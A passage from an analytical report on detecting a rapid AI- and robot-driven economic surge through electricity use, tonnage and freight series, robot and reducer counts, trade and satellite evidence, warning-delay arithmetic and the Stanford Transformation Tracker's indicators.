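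Trading partners' records could also help if a government published misleadingly smooth figures. Fernald and Spiegel (2019), in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, found that China's official GDP growth had barely fluctuated around its trend since 2013, while imports and an index of eight other indicators kept fluctuating. Such checks would be harder in countries that publish little data. According to the IEA, open data policies cover only about 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

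### How a surge would look in electricity data

In Binder's forecast, electricity generation doubles in about four years, an average growth rate of 19% a year, and doubles again in the next two, at 41% a year. US generation is growing far more slowly. EIA's November 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecasts a rise from 4,425 TWh in 2025 to 4,539 TWh in 2026, or 2.6%, followed by 1.2% growth in 2027. Before the energy crises of the 1970s, electricity sales grew by more than 5% a year, according to ACEEE's *Why Is Electricity Use No Longer Growing?*

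Growth would probably not reach 19% in the first year, because power plants take time to build. The table starts from 2025 generation and compares steady growth of 19% with a slower start of 8% in the first year, then 14%, 22% and 33%. The slower-start rates are invented, but they also double generation in four years.

| Years from start | Growth of 2.6% a year (TWh) | Steady 19% a year (TWh) | Slow start (TWh) |
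|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,540 | 5,260 | 4,780 |
| 2 | 4,660 | 6,260 | 5,450 |
| 3 | 4,780 | 7,440 | 6,650 |
| 4 | 4,900 | 8,850 | 8,840 |

Even the slow start would be hard to mistake for normal growth. It would add about 350 TWh in the first year, while the largest annual rise in US electricity sales from 2016 to 2025 was 3.6%. By the second year, growth would be more than five times the current rate. This conclusion holds for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2, since 19% growth in electricity use would then imply output growth of between 9.5% and 38%.

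Total electricity use is a weak early signal of a surge. Binder expects electricity generation to grow more slowly than the automated sector, which starts from a tiny base. If the fastest-growing industries used a fifth of industrial electricity, or about 5% of the national total, doubling their output in a year would raise industrial use by 20% but total use by only 5%. A government that watched only the total could easily miss the early stage.

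A shortage of power could delay the signal further. The IEA reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and that manufacturers are struggling to meet demand. If robot factories could not get enough electricity from new plants, they would have to outbid other users. Total use might then hardly change while industry's share rose, so the split between sectors would be a better warning signal than the total.

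Electricity prices might rise first, but fuel costs and spending on the transmission grid can also push them up without any rise in factory output. In August 2026, industrial customers paid 7.3% more per kilowatt-hour than a year earlier even though they used less, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026).

### Data centres and other false alarms

American electricity use is already growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The table shows the latest official figures for each sector except transport, which uses little electricity.

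| Sector | Sales in 2025 (TWh) | Change from 2024 | First half of 2026, change from a year earlier | August 2026, change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 1,515 | +2.2% | −0.6% | +7.9% |
| Commercial | 1,493 | +2.9% | +3.3% | +5.1% |
| Industrial | 1,042 | +0.7% | +0.8% | −1.5% |
| Total | 4,058 | +2.1% | +1.2% | +4.6% |

Total electricity use can be a misleading signal. In August 2026 it rose 4.6%, largely because 45 states needed more air conditioning than in the previous August, while industrial use fell. Industrial sales are much steadier. Between January 2025 and June 2026, sales in every month were within about 3% of the same month a year earlier, so a lasting rise of 8% would stand out.

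Most of the growth outside homes is in the commercial sector, which usually includes data centres. The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%. Its 2026 report projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh by 2030, while its November World Energy Outlook projected 1,000 TWh. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres as a major cause.

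This growth would trigger any alarm set just above the old trend, but it is small next to Binder's scenario. A rise from 485 to 1,000 TWh over five years averages about 100 TWh a year worldwide. In the slow-start example, the United States alone adds more than three times that in the first year. Data centres are therefore likely to cause false alarms at growth rates of 2 to 4%, but not at 10%. Other new uses, such as electric vehicles, heat pumps and air conditioners, also raise the baseline. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts worldwide growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

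Sector figures should help to separate computing from manufacturing. If commercial use rises quickly while industrial use stays flat, as happened in the first half of 2026, the likely cause is data centres. But EIA warns that utilities may classify customers by how much power they use instead of by what they do, and that reclassifying customers can change the figures. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses nearly 9 TWh. If utilities counted ten such centres as industrial, industrial sales would rise by about 8%, and the early stage of a surge in physical output might look the same.

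Regional figures have a similar weakness. Koomey found that electricity use grew much faster in Texas and in the mid-Atlantic grid, which serves the data-centre hub of northern Virginia, than elsewhere. A rise spread across the older manufacturing states would be harder to attribute to computing. In Texas, though, data centres and factories are growing together. An EIA forecast quoted by Facilities Dive is for national industrial use to grow by 4.0% in 2027, with the strongest growth in both sectors in the region that includes Texas. An alarm set at 3% growth in industrial use would therefore go off even if growth only matched that ordinary forecast.

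The weekly pattern of demand might offer another clue. Businesses normally use much more electricity during working hours from Monday to Friday. Robots could work through nights and weekends, so demand from factories would become flatter as automation spread. However, data centres also run around the clock, and the hourly figures do not separate their demand from that of factories.

The simplest solution would be to measure data centres' electricity use and subtract it from the total. EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot surveys in March of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia, with each company asked to report on only one data centre. The pilots also covered on-site generation. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), EIA planned to finish them by the end of September and then develop a mandatory national survey.

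Utilities could provide a faster answer, because they already know who their largest customers are. Blonz and Williams suggested that utilities prepare real-time figures on power use by industry, such as food processing, and share them confidentially with regulators or the Federal Reserve. When Blonz and Williams wrote in 2020, smart meters, which record use automatically, made up about half of American meters, and the number was growing by around 10% a year. The main obstacle is getting utilities to take part, since many stopped answering the Federal Reserve's old voluntary survey.

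## Tonnage and counts of goods as warning signals

Electricity figures can show that factories are running harder, but not what they are making. Other series measure goods directly, in tonnes or units, and most of these need no price index either. Trade associations collect many of them, so a government would have to look beyond its own statistical agencies.

### The series that exist

Steel has the best coverage. The World Steel Association (worldsteel) collects monthly tonnages from 70 countries that made about 98% of the world's steel in 2025. On 24 November 2026 it published their October output, which was 142.4 million tonnes, 1.1% less than a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Steel output rises as global production falls*. Figures for single countries and regions vary much more. German output in October was 9.6% lower than a year earlier, although it was up 2.5% over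 the first ten months. In July, output rose by 4.9% in North America and fell by 13.4% in the Middle East, according to worldsteel's *July 2026 crude steel production*.

China publishes the widest set of monthly counts. *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026*, from its National Bureau of Statistics, covers metals, ethylene, vehicles and electricity, and the bureau also counts cement, machine tools and robots. The International Copper Study Group, an intergovernmental body, compiles world totals for copper.

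Freight figures cover goods on the move. The Association of American Railroads counts carloads and containers every week, and trade magazines report the totals within days, as in Progressive Railroading's *US freight railroads log traffic increase for Week 47*. The American Trucking Associations (ATA) publishes a monthly index of truck tonnage, and the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics combines truck freight with freight carried by other kinds of transport. Large ports count the containers they handle.

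The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and, in the United States, the Association for Manufacturing Technology track orders for machine tools, the lathes, mills and grinders that cut metal parts for other machines. The International Federation of Robotics counts the industrial robots that factories install.

| Series | Publisher | Unit | Frequency | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel, world | worldsteel | Tonnes | Monthly | 3 to 4 weeks |
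| Cement, metals, machine tools and robots, China | National Bureau of Statistics of China | Tonnes or units | Monthly | About 2 weeks |
| Refined copper, world | International Copper Study Group | Tonnes | Monthly | About 2 months |
| Rail freight, US | Association of American Railroads | Carloads and containers | Weekly | A few days |
| Truck freight, US | American Trucking Associations | Index of tonnage | Monthly | 3 to 4 weeks |
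| All freight, US | Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Index | Monthly | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Port traffic | Individual ports | Containers | Monthly | About 2 weeks |
| Machine tool orders, Japan | Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association | Yen | Monthly | About 10 days |
| Machine tool orders, US | Association for Manufacturing Technology | Dollars and units | Monthly | About 6 weeks |
| Robots installed, world | International Federation of Robotics | Units | Yearly | About 9 months |

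Most tonnage figures and counts of goods arrive years before the annual surveys used to revise GDP. The robot count, which seems the most relevant, has the longest delay.

### What weight captures and misses

Tonnage follows construction and heavy industry closely, because buildings, bridges, ships and large machines are mostly steel and concrete. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output is machinery, materials, energy and factories, so steel tonnage would have to rise sharply at some point.

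Robots themselves would barely show up in tonnage statistics. Ten million humanoid robots at 60 kilograms each would weigh 600,000 tonnes, about 0.03% of annual world steel production. Chips and drones also weigh very little for what they do. A government that tracked only steel would see the new factories and power plants but learn almost nothing about the robots inside them.

China's figures for October 2026 show how far the weight and value of output can diverge. The figures come from *国家统计局：10月份规模以上工业增加值增长4.8%* (2026), a copy of the official release on the Chinese finance portal 金融界.

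| China, October 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Crude steel (tonnes) | −1.6% |
| Cement (tonnes) | −1.3% |
| Flat glass (weight cases) | −16.0% |
| Coal (tonnes) | −5.8% |
| Machine tools (units) | +19.0% |
| Chips (units) | +21.9% |
| Industrial robots (units) | +26.0% |
| Value added in high-tech manufacturing, after price changes | +17.6% |
| Value added in all industry, after price changes | +4.8% |

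Chinese equipment manufacturing grew by 10.6%, according to People's Daily Online's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026), but the tonnages alone would have suggested that industry was in a mild recession. The heavy goods in these figures mostly go into buildings, and cement output was down 7.9% over the first ten months. Even electricity generation fell by 2.1% in October.

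The value figures may instead have been too high. Only 254 of the 626 products the bureau counts grew in October. Smartphone output fell 29% and personal computer output fell 23%, while value added in the computer and electronics industry rose 19.4%. More and better chips could explain that, but so could a price index that counted part of the price increase from the memory shortage as better quality. The counts of robots and machine tools are the best evidence that at least part of the shift was real, because they don't depend on a price index.

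Better design also makes products lighter. An American aluminium drinks can weighed about 21 grams in the early 1970s and weighs about 13 grams now, so a manufacturer can make the same number of cans with over a third less metal. AI engineers would probably look for similar savings in every product, and tonnage would then understate growth by more each year.

Another weakness of freight series is that they measure the movement of goods, not their production. The truck index fell by 1.8% in October after a strong gain in September. *ATA Truck Tonnage Index declined 1.8% in October* (Guthrie, 2026) links the September gain to rising imports. The index covers only hauliers that carry goods for other companies, and it was still higher than a year earlier (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Truck Tonnage Slips, Carrier Outlook Improves*, 2026). The same kind of traffic helped lift the government's combined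 freight index, as *Trucking helps lift US freight index for second straight month in September* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported in mid-November.

A tonne of steel that travels from a mill to a warehouse, then to a factory and a buyer, counts three times in freight statistics. If automated plants stood side by side and passed parts to one another, the same tonne might count once or not at all. Chinese robot makers, their suppliers and many of their customers already share manufacturing districts, so freight per robot could fall as production rose.

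### When tonnes become a target

Soviet planners set many factories' output targets in tonnes, and the factories responded by making heavier goods. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that lighting factories made chandeliers as heavy as they could to meet their targets. In a much-repeated example, glassworks with targets in tonnes made panes that were too thick, and when planners switched to square metres, the panes were so thin that they broke. A cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* showed a nail factory that had met its target with one enormous nail. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

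China's Great Leap Forward shows that a production target can even create the appearance of a surge. In 1958 the government set out to double steel output, and millions of people smelted scrap and ore in backyard furnaces. Official output rose from about 5 million tonnes to 11 million in a year. About 3 million tonnes of that was too poor to use, so usable output grew by roughly half. A foreign observer who saw only the tonnage would have recorded a doubling time of one year.

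Today's tonnages are more trustworthy because few steelmakers gain by exaggerating them. That could change if governments began to judge their own standing by physical output. This is most likely to happen with robots, since some governments already have national robot strategies. A subsidy for each robot installed would encourage factories to buy cheap ones, whether or not they had work for them.

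### Counting robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the fullest recent estimate of robot production. It covers world output of five types of robot in 2025 and the trend since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
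| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The doubling time averages about three years across the types, but that average describes none of them well, and it gives equal weight to humanoids and vacuum cleaners. Adding up the units would be worse, because humanoids make up about 0.03% of the total, and their output could double several times without noticeably changing the sum.

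A single total could be misleading. According to China's monthly release, its factories made 82,846 industrial robots in October, 26% more than a year earlier, and 1.58 million service robots, 4.9% fewer. The combined count fell by almost 4%.

The humanoid trend is the most dramatic and the least reliable. Growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Denain and Rivière also note that most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, so buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security. If the 2022–2025 trends continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they call this projection much more speculative than the others.

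Even the long-established count of industrial robots is uncertain. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, 354,000 of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 worldwide in 2026. But China's statistics bureau counted 874,141 industrial robots made in China in the first ten months of 2026. That exceeds the federation's worldwide figure, so exports cannot explain the gap, and the two bodies must be counting different sets of machines.

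A minister who asked how fast robot production was growing could be told that it would double in two and a half years or in eight, depending on the source. China's count was up 32% over those ten months, which implies doubling in two and a half years. The federation's world count grew by 11% in 2025, which implies doubling in six to seven years, and Epoch AI's trend for robotic arms implies eight. These figures could all be correct, because they cover different periods and regions.

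Which industries buy robots may be more informative than how many robots there are. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports the federation's breakdown for China in 2025. Electronics factories installed 96,400 robots, up 16%, car factories installed 78,900, up 38%, and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, up 44%. Metal and machinery comes closest to machines that make machines, so several more years of such growth there would be more significant than the same growth in car plants.

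### Robots that differ or stand idle

A count weights every robot equally. Chinese companies now sell four-legged robots for about $1,600, more than 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges for its own. A shift to cheap models could raise the count several-fold while the work done rises much less. A count can also miss growth. If new robots can do twice as much work as last year's but the number made stays flat, the count doesn't change.

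Robots also differ in how many hours they run. A million robots running two hours a day supply 2 million hours of work a day, while 300,000 running 20 hours a day supply 6 million. The second fleet would still look smaller in every existing statistic.

The federation's figure of 5 million robots in operation does not solve this problem, because it is an estimate rather than a count of working machines. The federation adds up past installations and assumes that each robot stays in service for 12 years. A robot that a factory bought for a demonstration and then left unused stays in the total for all 12 years. Robots that a company builds for its own use might never enter the total, because the federation relies largely on reports from robot suppliers.

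Hours of robot work would be a better measure than the number of robots made or installed. Robots record their own running time, and manufacturers often collect those records for maintenance, but no agency publishes a series on robot hours.

### Orders, components and new factories

Robot counts rise only after someone has built the factories that make the robots, and those factories need machine tools. Orders for machine tools should therefore rise before output does, and by a much larger percentage. Suppose a company has 100 machines, replaces eight a year and expands by 2% a year, so it orders ten machines annually. If it decides to double its output next year, it must order 108, almost 11 times as many, while its output is still unchanged.

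The same arithmetic makes orders a noisy signal. If the company merely raised its growth from 2% to 7%, its orders would rise by half, from 10 to 15. Machine tool orders swing this much in ordinary booms and slumps. During shortages, buyers also tend to order the same machine from several suppliers and then cancel the extra orders. A rise in orders would be strong evidence of a surge only if it were far larger than those in past recoveries and lasted several quarters.

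Binder notes that machine tools are already in short supply, so waiting times would probably lengthen before deliveries increased. A company that made its own machine tools would not order them from others, though it would probably have to buy its first ones.

New factories are the next visible step. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no obstacle, and at least two years in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, so the count of humanoids would barely reflect the change in its first year.

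Binder's model allows half a year for construction in its slowest case, which is about right for the quickest Chinese projects but much too short for new American ones. Slower construction would delay the surge in the United States, but it would also leave more time to give a warning between the first building sites and the first extra output.

Construction spending has produced a large false alarm before. US spending on factory building roughly tripled between early 2021 and 2024, helped by federal subsidies for chip and battery plants, but factory output stayed almost flat. Those plants were expensive, slow to start and few in number. The floor area and intended products of new factories would be a better guide than spending. Construction employment would help very little. Denain and Rivière calculate that factories able to make 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square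 feet and 40,000 construction workers, about 0.5% of Americans who work in construction.

#### Reducers

Among robot parts, the one to watch is the precision reducer, a compact set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each part with the number that each robot needs. Their typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

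3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, give the same limit of about half a million humanoids, since the world makes about 2 million reducers and each robot needs four. This limit is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The real limit is lower because other machines use some of the supply.

At these rates, humanoids used about 3% of the world's planetary reducers in 2025. If production kept doubling every six months, they would need about a quarter of the present supply after a year and a half, and all of it after two and a half years. Reducer makers would have to expand well before then, or humanoid production would stall. The early doublings would be hard to see in reducer sales, because a rise from 3% to 6% of the market is a small change for suppliers.

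Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a sudden rise in demand, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with one. A count of reducers could therefore help distinguish steady growth from a surge, but no statistical agency publishes one, and the American gear makers' own production reports have ended. The number of reducers per robot could also change. Designs like Tesla's current humanoid, which has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand, could triple it, while simple grippers with better software could lower it.

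Counts of other parts would give no warning. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoid robots would use less than 0.1% of them. Bearings, batteries and wiring are also too plentiful for robots to change the totals much at first.

#### How fast counts could rise

Denain and Rivière examined how quickly production of complex goods has grown in emergencies. Annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold before the Second World War demand shock to 2.8-fold after it. Annual growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. American synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry despite heavy government funding. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

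Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand took off at the end of 2027, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production then kept doubling every year, the plausible range would put 20 million humanoids in use about four to five years after demand took off. Binder's model, which uses a completely different kind of data, passes 20 million robots around year four. The agreement is partly luck, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, while Binder assumes full automation. Still, it suggests that a surge could be consistent with production of only tens of thousands of robots a year during its first year or two, but not later.

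### Countries that publish little

If a surge began in a country that keeps its production figures secret, its trading partners' records would be the most direct substitute, as the earlier work on Chinese GDP found. A country without its own machine tool industry would have to import tools and reducers, and Japan, Germany and China would record those exports by product and destination. Traders can hide the destination by sending goods through a third country. After Western governments restricted trade with Russia in 2022, European exports to Kyrgyzstan jumped, and many of the goods went on to Russia. A country that already made its own machine tools would leave much less evidence in trade records.

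Large cargo ships are harder to disguise because international rules require most of them to broadcast their identity and position. The messages also include how deep the ship sits in the water, which analysts can use to estimate how much ore or coal a port has received. The IMF's PortWatch project publishes daily estimates for ports around the world. These estimates can be wrong because crews enter the depth by hand and sometimes switch off the transmitter. They also don't include ore that arrives by rail or from a domestic mine.

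Satellite images show new roofs, roads and power lines within weeks. Denain and Rivière's figures imply roughly 0.09 humanoid robots a year per square foot of roof, so a plant of a million square feet might make 90,000 a year. But that density is based on the expected output of one American plant, Agility Robotics' RoboFab. The plant actually makes 150 to 500 robots a year in 70,000 square feet, 12 to 40 times fewer than the density implies. Satellite images can show that a country is building capacity on a large scale, but an estimate of its output could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

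Night-time lights give a cruder measure of the whole economy. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil concluded in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012) that, for countries with the worst statistics, the best estimate of growth gives about equal weight to official figures and lights. Their estimates differed from official growth rates by up to three percentage points a year. An error of that size would matter little if output were doubling.

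The best test of how well outsiders can count a secretive country's machines comes from the Second World War. Allied analysts wanted to know how many tanks Germany was making, and they recorded the serial numbers on captured ones. If a factory numbers its tanks from one upwards, and analysts have *k* tanks of which the highest number is *m*, a good estimate of the total is

*m* + *m*/*k* − 1

If the highest serial number on five captured tanks is 100, the estimated total is 119, because the range of unseen numbers above the highest is probably about as wide as the average gap between the numbers below it. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, later compared such estimates of monthly production with German records.

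| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The estimate from serial numbers was 39% too high in the first case and within 10% in the other two. Conventional intelligence estimates were too high by a factor of four to eight. Gearbox numbers were among the most useful because the makers had numbered gearboxes in unbroken sequences.

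Serial numbers on the reducers and motors in exported robots could provide the same evidence today if manufacturers numbered the parts in order. Manufacturers could easily scramble the numbers if they knew anyone was counting.

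## How soon each signal would give a warning

A warning comes in time if a government can still act on it. Suppose output doubles every *T* months and the warning delay is *L* months. When the warning arrives, output has already grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

| Warning delay | Output doubles every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
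| 2 years | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 32 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Economists took about five years to recognise the full extent of the 1970s productivity slowdown. A similar delay would be awkward if output doubled every four years and disastrous if it doubled every year.

Output also keeps growing while the government responds. If the response takes *R* months to have an effect, the factor becomes 2^((*L* + *R*)/*T*). Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes at least two years to build in most Western countries. Suppose a government answered a rival's surge by building its own factories, and the rival's output doubled every year. By the time the factories opened, the rival's output would have grown at least fourfold after an instant warning, 6.7-fold after a nine-month delay and 16-fold after a two-year delay. Faster statistics could reduce the last two figures, but not below fourfold.

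However, a sector that has grown 16-fold may still be too small to matter, so a government needs a deadline as well as a growth factor. One candidate is the date when automated factories produce as much as all of today's industry, because their owner could then use that much extra output to make weapons. A warning is in time if *L* + *R* is shorter than the time from the start of the surge to that date.

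### An invented surge, year by year

This illustration uses invented numbers. A self-expanding sector, in which robots build more robots and the plants that supply them, starts at 0.1% of GDP, slightly less than AI production's share in 2023. Its output doubles every year at constant prices, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Industry is a tenth of GDP, so the sector starts at 1% of industrial output. It also starts out using 1% of industrial electricity and making a fifth of the country's robots. Other industrial users increase their electricity use by 1% a year, and other robot makers expand by 11% a year, the rate at which factory robot installations grew worldwide in 2025.

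The sector adds about 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 2.8 over the next five years. The table shows growth in each series. The last column assumes that Federal Reserve staff estimate the sector's output from hours worked, that those hours fall by 10% a year, and that staff assume output per hour rises by 2%.

| Year | GDP | Robots made | Industrial electricity use | Factory index, sector's goods counted | Factory index, sector estimated from hours |
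|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 29% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 39% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 51% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 64% | 8.2% | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 76% | 14.3% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 4.8% | 85% | 24.3% | 24.2% | 1.9% |

Growth counts as a warning only if it passes a threshold that it rarely reaches in ordinary years. For GDP, 3.8% is a reasonable threshold because the economy grew that fast during the computer boom of 1996 to 1998. For robots, a 50% threshold would be higher than the 44% rise in installations at Chinese metal and machinery factories in 2025. For industrial electricity, 5% is well above the official forecasts of 1.2% for 2026 and 2.7% for 2027 reported in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). A 5% threshold also works for the factory index, though the index can pass it when industry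 recovers from a deep recession.

Suppose the surge begins in January 2027. The sector would match today's whole industry after about 6.6 years, in August 2033. The next table adds the usual publication delay to the first year in which each series passes its bar.

| Signal | First year past the bar | Figure published | Sector's growth by then | Time left before August 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
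| Robot count, if published monthly | 2029 | January 2030 | 8-fold | 3.6 years |
| Factory index, sector's goods counted | 2029 | January 2030 | 8-fold | 3.6 years |
| Industrial electricity use | 2030 | February 2031 | 18-fold | 2.5 years |
| Factory index estimated from hours, after correction | 2029 | Autumn 2031 | 28-fold | 1.8 years |
| GDP | 2032 | January 2033 | 68-fold | 7 months |

A government that needed two years to respond could use the first three signals but not the last two. GDP's warning delay is six years because the sector is a tiny part of the total. BEA already publishes GDP a month after the year ends, so faster publication would barely shorten the delay.

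The index estimated from hours never passes its warning threshold before the annual surveys correct it. True growth exceeds published growth by 1.1 percentage points in 2027, 2.0 points in 2028 and 3.8 points in 2029. If survey data took nearly two years to arrive, as they did in 2026, the Federal Reserve would make these corrections in the autumns of 2029, 2030 and 2031. The first would look routine, since annual data change estimated growth by 0.9 points on average. The second would be slightly larger than any upward revision from 1994 to 2022, and the third would be unmistakable.

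The robot count gives an early warning mainly because the sector starts with a fifth of the market. If it started with 2%, growth in the count would not pass 50% until year 8, two years after GDP passed its own threshold. The threshold for robots has to be high because robot production already grows fast, and a sector that starts small takes a long time to push total growth above it. The annual worldwide count would also be slower, since with a nine-month publication delay the 2029 figure would arrive in September 2030.

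Total electricity use would also give a warning later than industrial use. If industry uses a quarter of all electricity and other use grows by 2% a year, total use would grow by 3.6% in year 4, no more than the largest annual rise from 2016 to 2025, and by 5.3% in year 5.

### Other starting sizes and prices

At constant prices, the sector's contribution to GDP growth roughly doubles every year. If its starting share is *s*, it adds about *c* percentage points in year

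*n* = 1 + log₂(*c*/*s*)

A sector that starts at 0.1% of GDP adds three percentage points to GDP growth in about year 6. A sector that starts at one-tenth that size makes the same contribution about 3.3 years later, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. The table shows the first year in which GDP growth passes 3.8%, calculated with BEA's formula.

| Sector's starting share of GDP | Constant price | Price falls 30% a year | Price halves every year |
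|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Year 9 | Year 19 | Never |
| 0.1% | Year 6 | Year 11 | Never |
| 1% | Year 2 | Year 4 | Never |

The later dates are unrealistic, since no sector could keep doubling for 19 years without running out of ore, land or power, but they show how much the warning depends on prices. With a starting share of 0.1% and a price that falls 30% a year, the sector would match today's industry in physical terms more than four years before GDP growth passed the bar. The price would not affect physical counts. If machinery prices instead rose by 20% a year, as they might early in Binder's boom, GDP growth would pass the bar in year 5 rather than year 6.

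A larger starting share brings both the GDP warning and the deadline forward. At constant prices, the government would have 7 to 15 months left after the GDP warning in all three cases. GDP growth passes the warning threshold only once the sector is a few percent of the economy, which is already a large fraction of industry. To gain more time, a government would have to watch a narrower total than GDP. Industry is a tenth of GDP in this example, so an accurate industrial index gives its warning three years earlier.

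*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a different kind of surge, in which AI automates office work. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary revisions, which average 1.2 points for a quarter. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, which would be obvious within a quarter or two. The median answer in a survey of American adults was close to the middle scenario, in which GDP is 8% higher by 2030. If that gain comes on top of normal growth and builds evenly over four years, it adds about two points a year. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed in a single quarter's figure, but probably not in two full years of data.

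### The Transformation Tracker

The Transformation Tracker, described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), is the most developed public attempt to detect an AI-driven surge in economic data. The lab launched it in June 2026, initially called the "Takeoff Tracker", as part of a wider set of AI indicators. Its research team includes Phil Trammell, whose doubts about GDP appear earlier.

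The tracker builds on work by the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether growth in information technology and AI would cross a boundary after which economic growth rises rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that this singularity was not near.

The lab uses three of them: rising productivity growth, a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It leaves out the other three:

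- How easily capital can replace labour. Timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret.
- The ratio of capital to output. It might rise at first, as companies install machines before automation is complete, and fall later as each machine produces more. A change in either direction could therefore fit a surge.
- Productivity growth that the national accounts miss. By definition no official series records it, though the lab hopes to add its own estimates later.

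The lab then adds output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains, bringing the total to 12 indicators. The table gives the lab's ratings on 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Evidence for transformation | The lab's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
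| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not far outside its past range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Capital's supply-chain share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's supply-chain share, highest of any sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
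| Information equipment's share of all equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software's share of software and R&D | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and R&D's share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Primary energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Its May readings in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) were seven neutral, three mild and two strong.

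The supply-chain measures come closest to the idea of machines that make machines. They trace each dollar spent on a product back through all its suppliers and add up how much goes to owners of capital instead of workers. In the earlier example of a $120 robot, value added was $20 at the mine, $30 at the steelworks and $70 at the robot maker. If capital received $10, $12 and $38 of this, its supply-chain share would be $60 out of $120, or 50%. A share of 100% would mean that no step needed paid human work, which is the condition for Binder's fastest growth. The share can also rise because companies earn higher profits during a shortage, so a jump in the electronics figure might only reflect a chip shortage.

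Real interest rates could move earlier than anything else in the table. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. But this would happen only if investors already expected a surge, and other causes, such as heavy government borrowing, can also raise rates.

### How the tracker sets its thresholds

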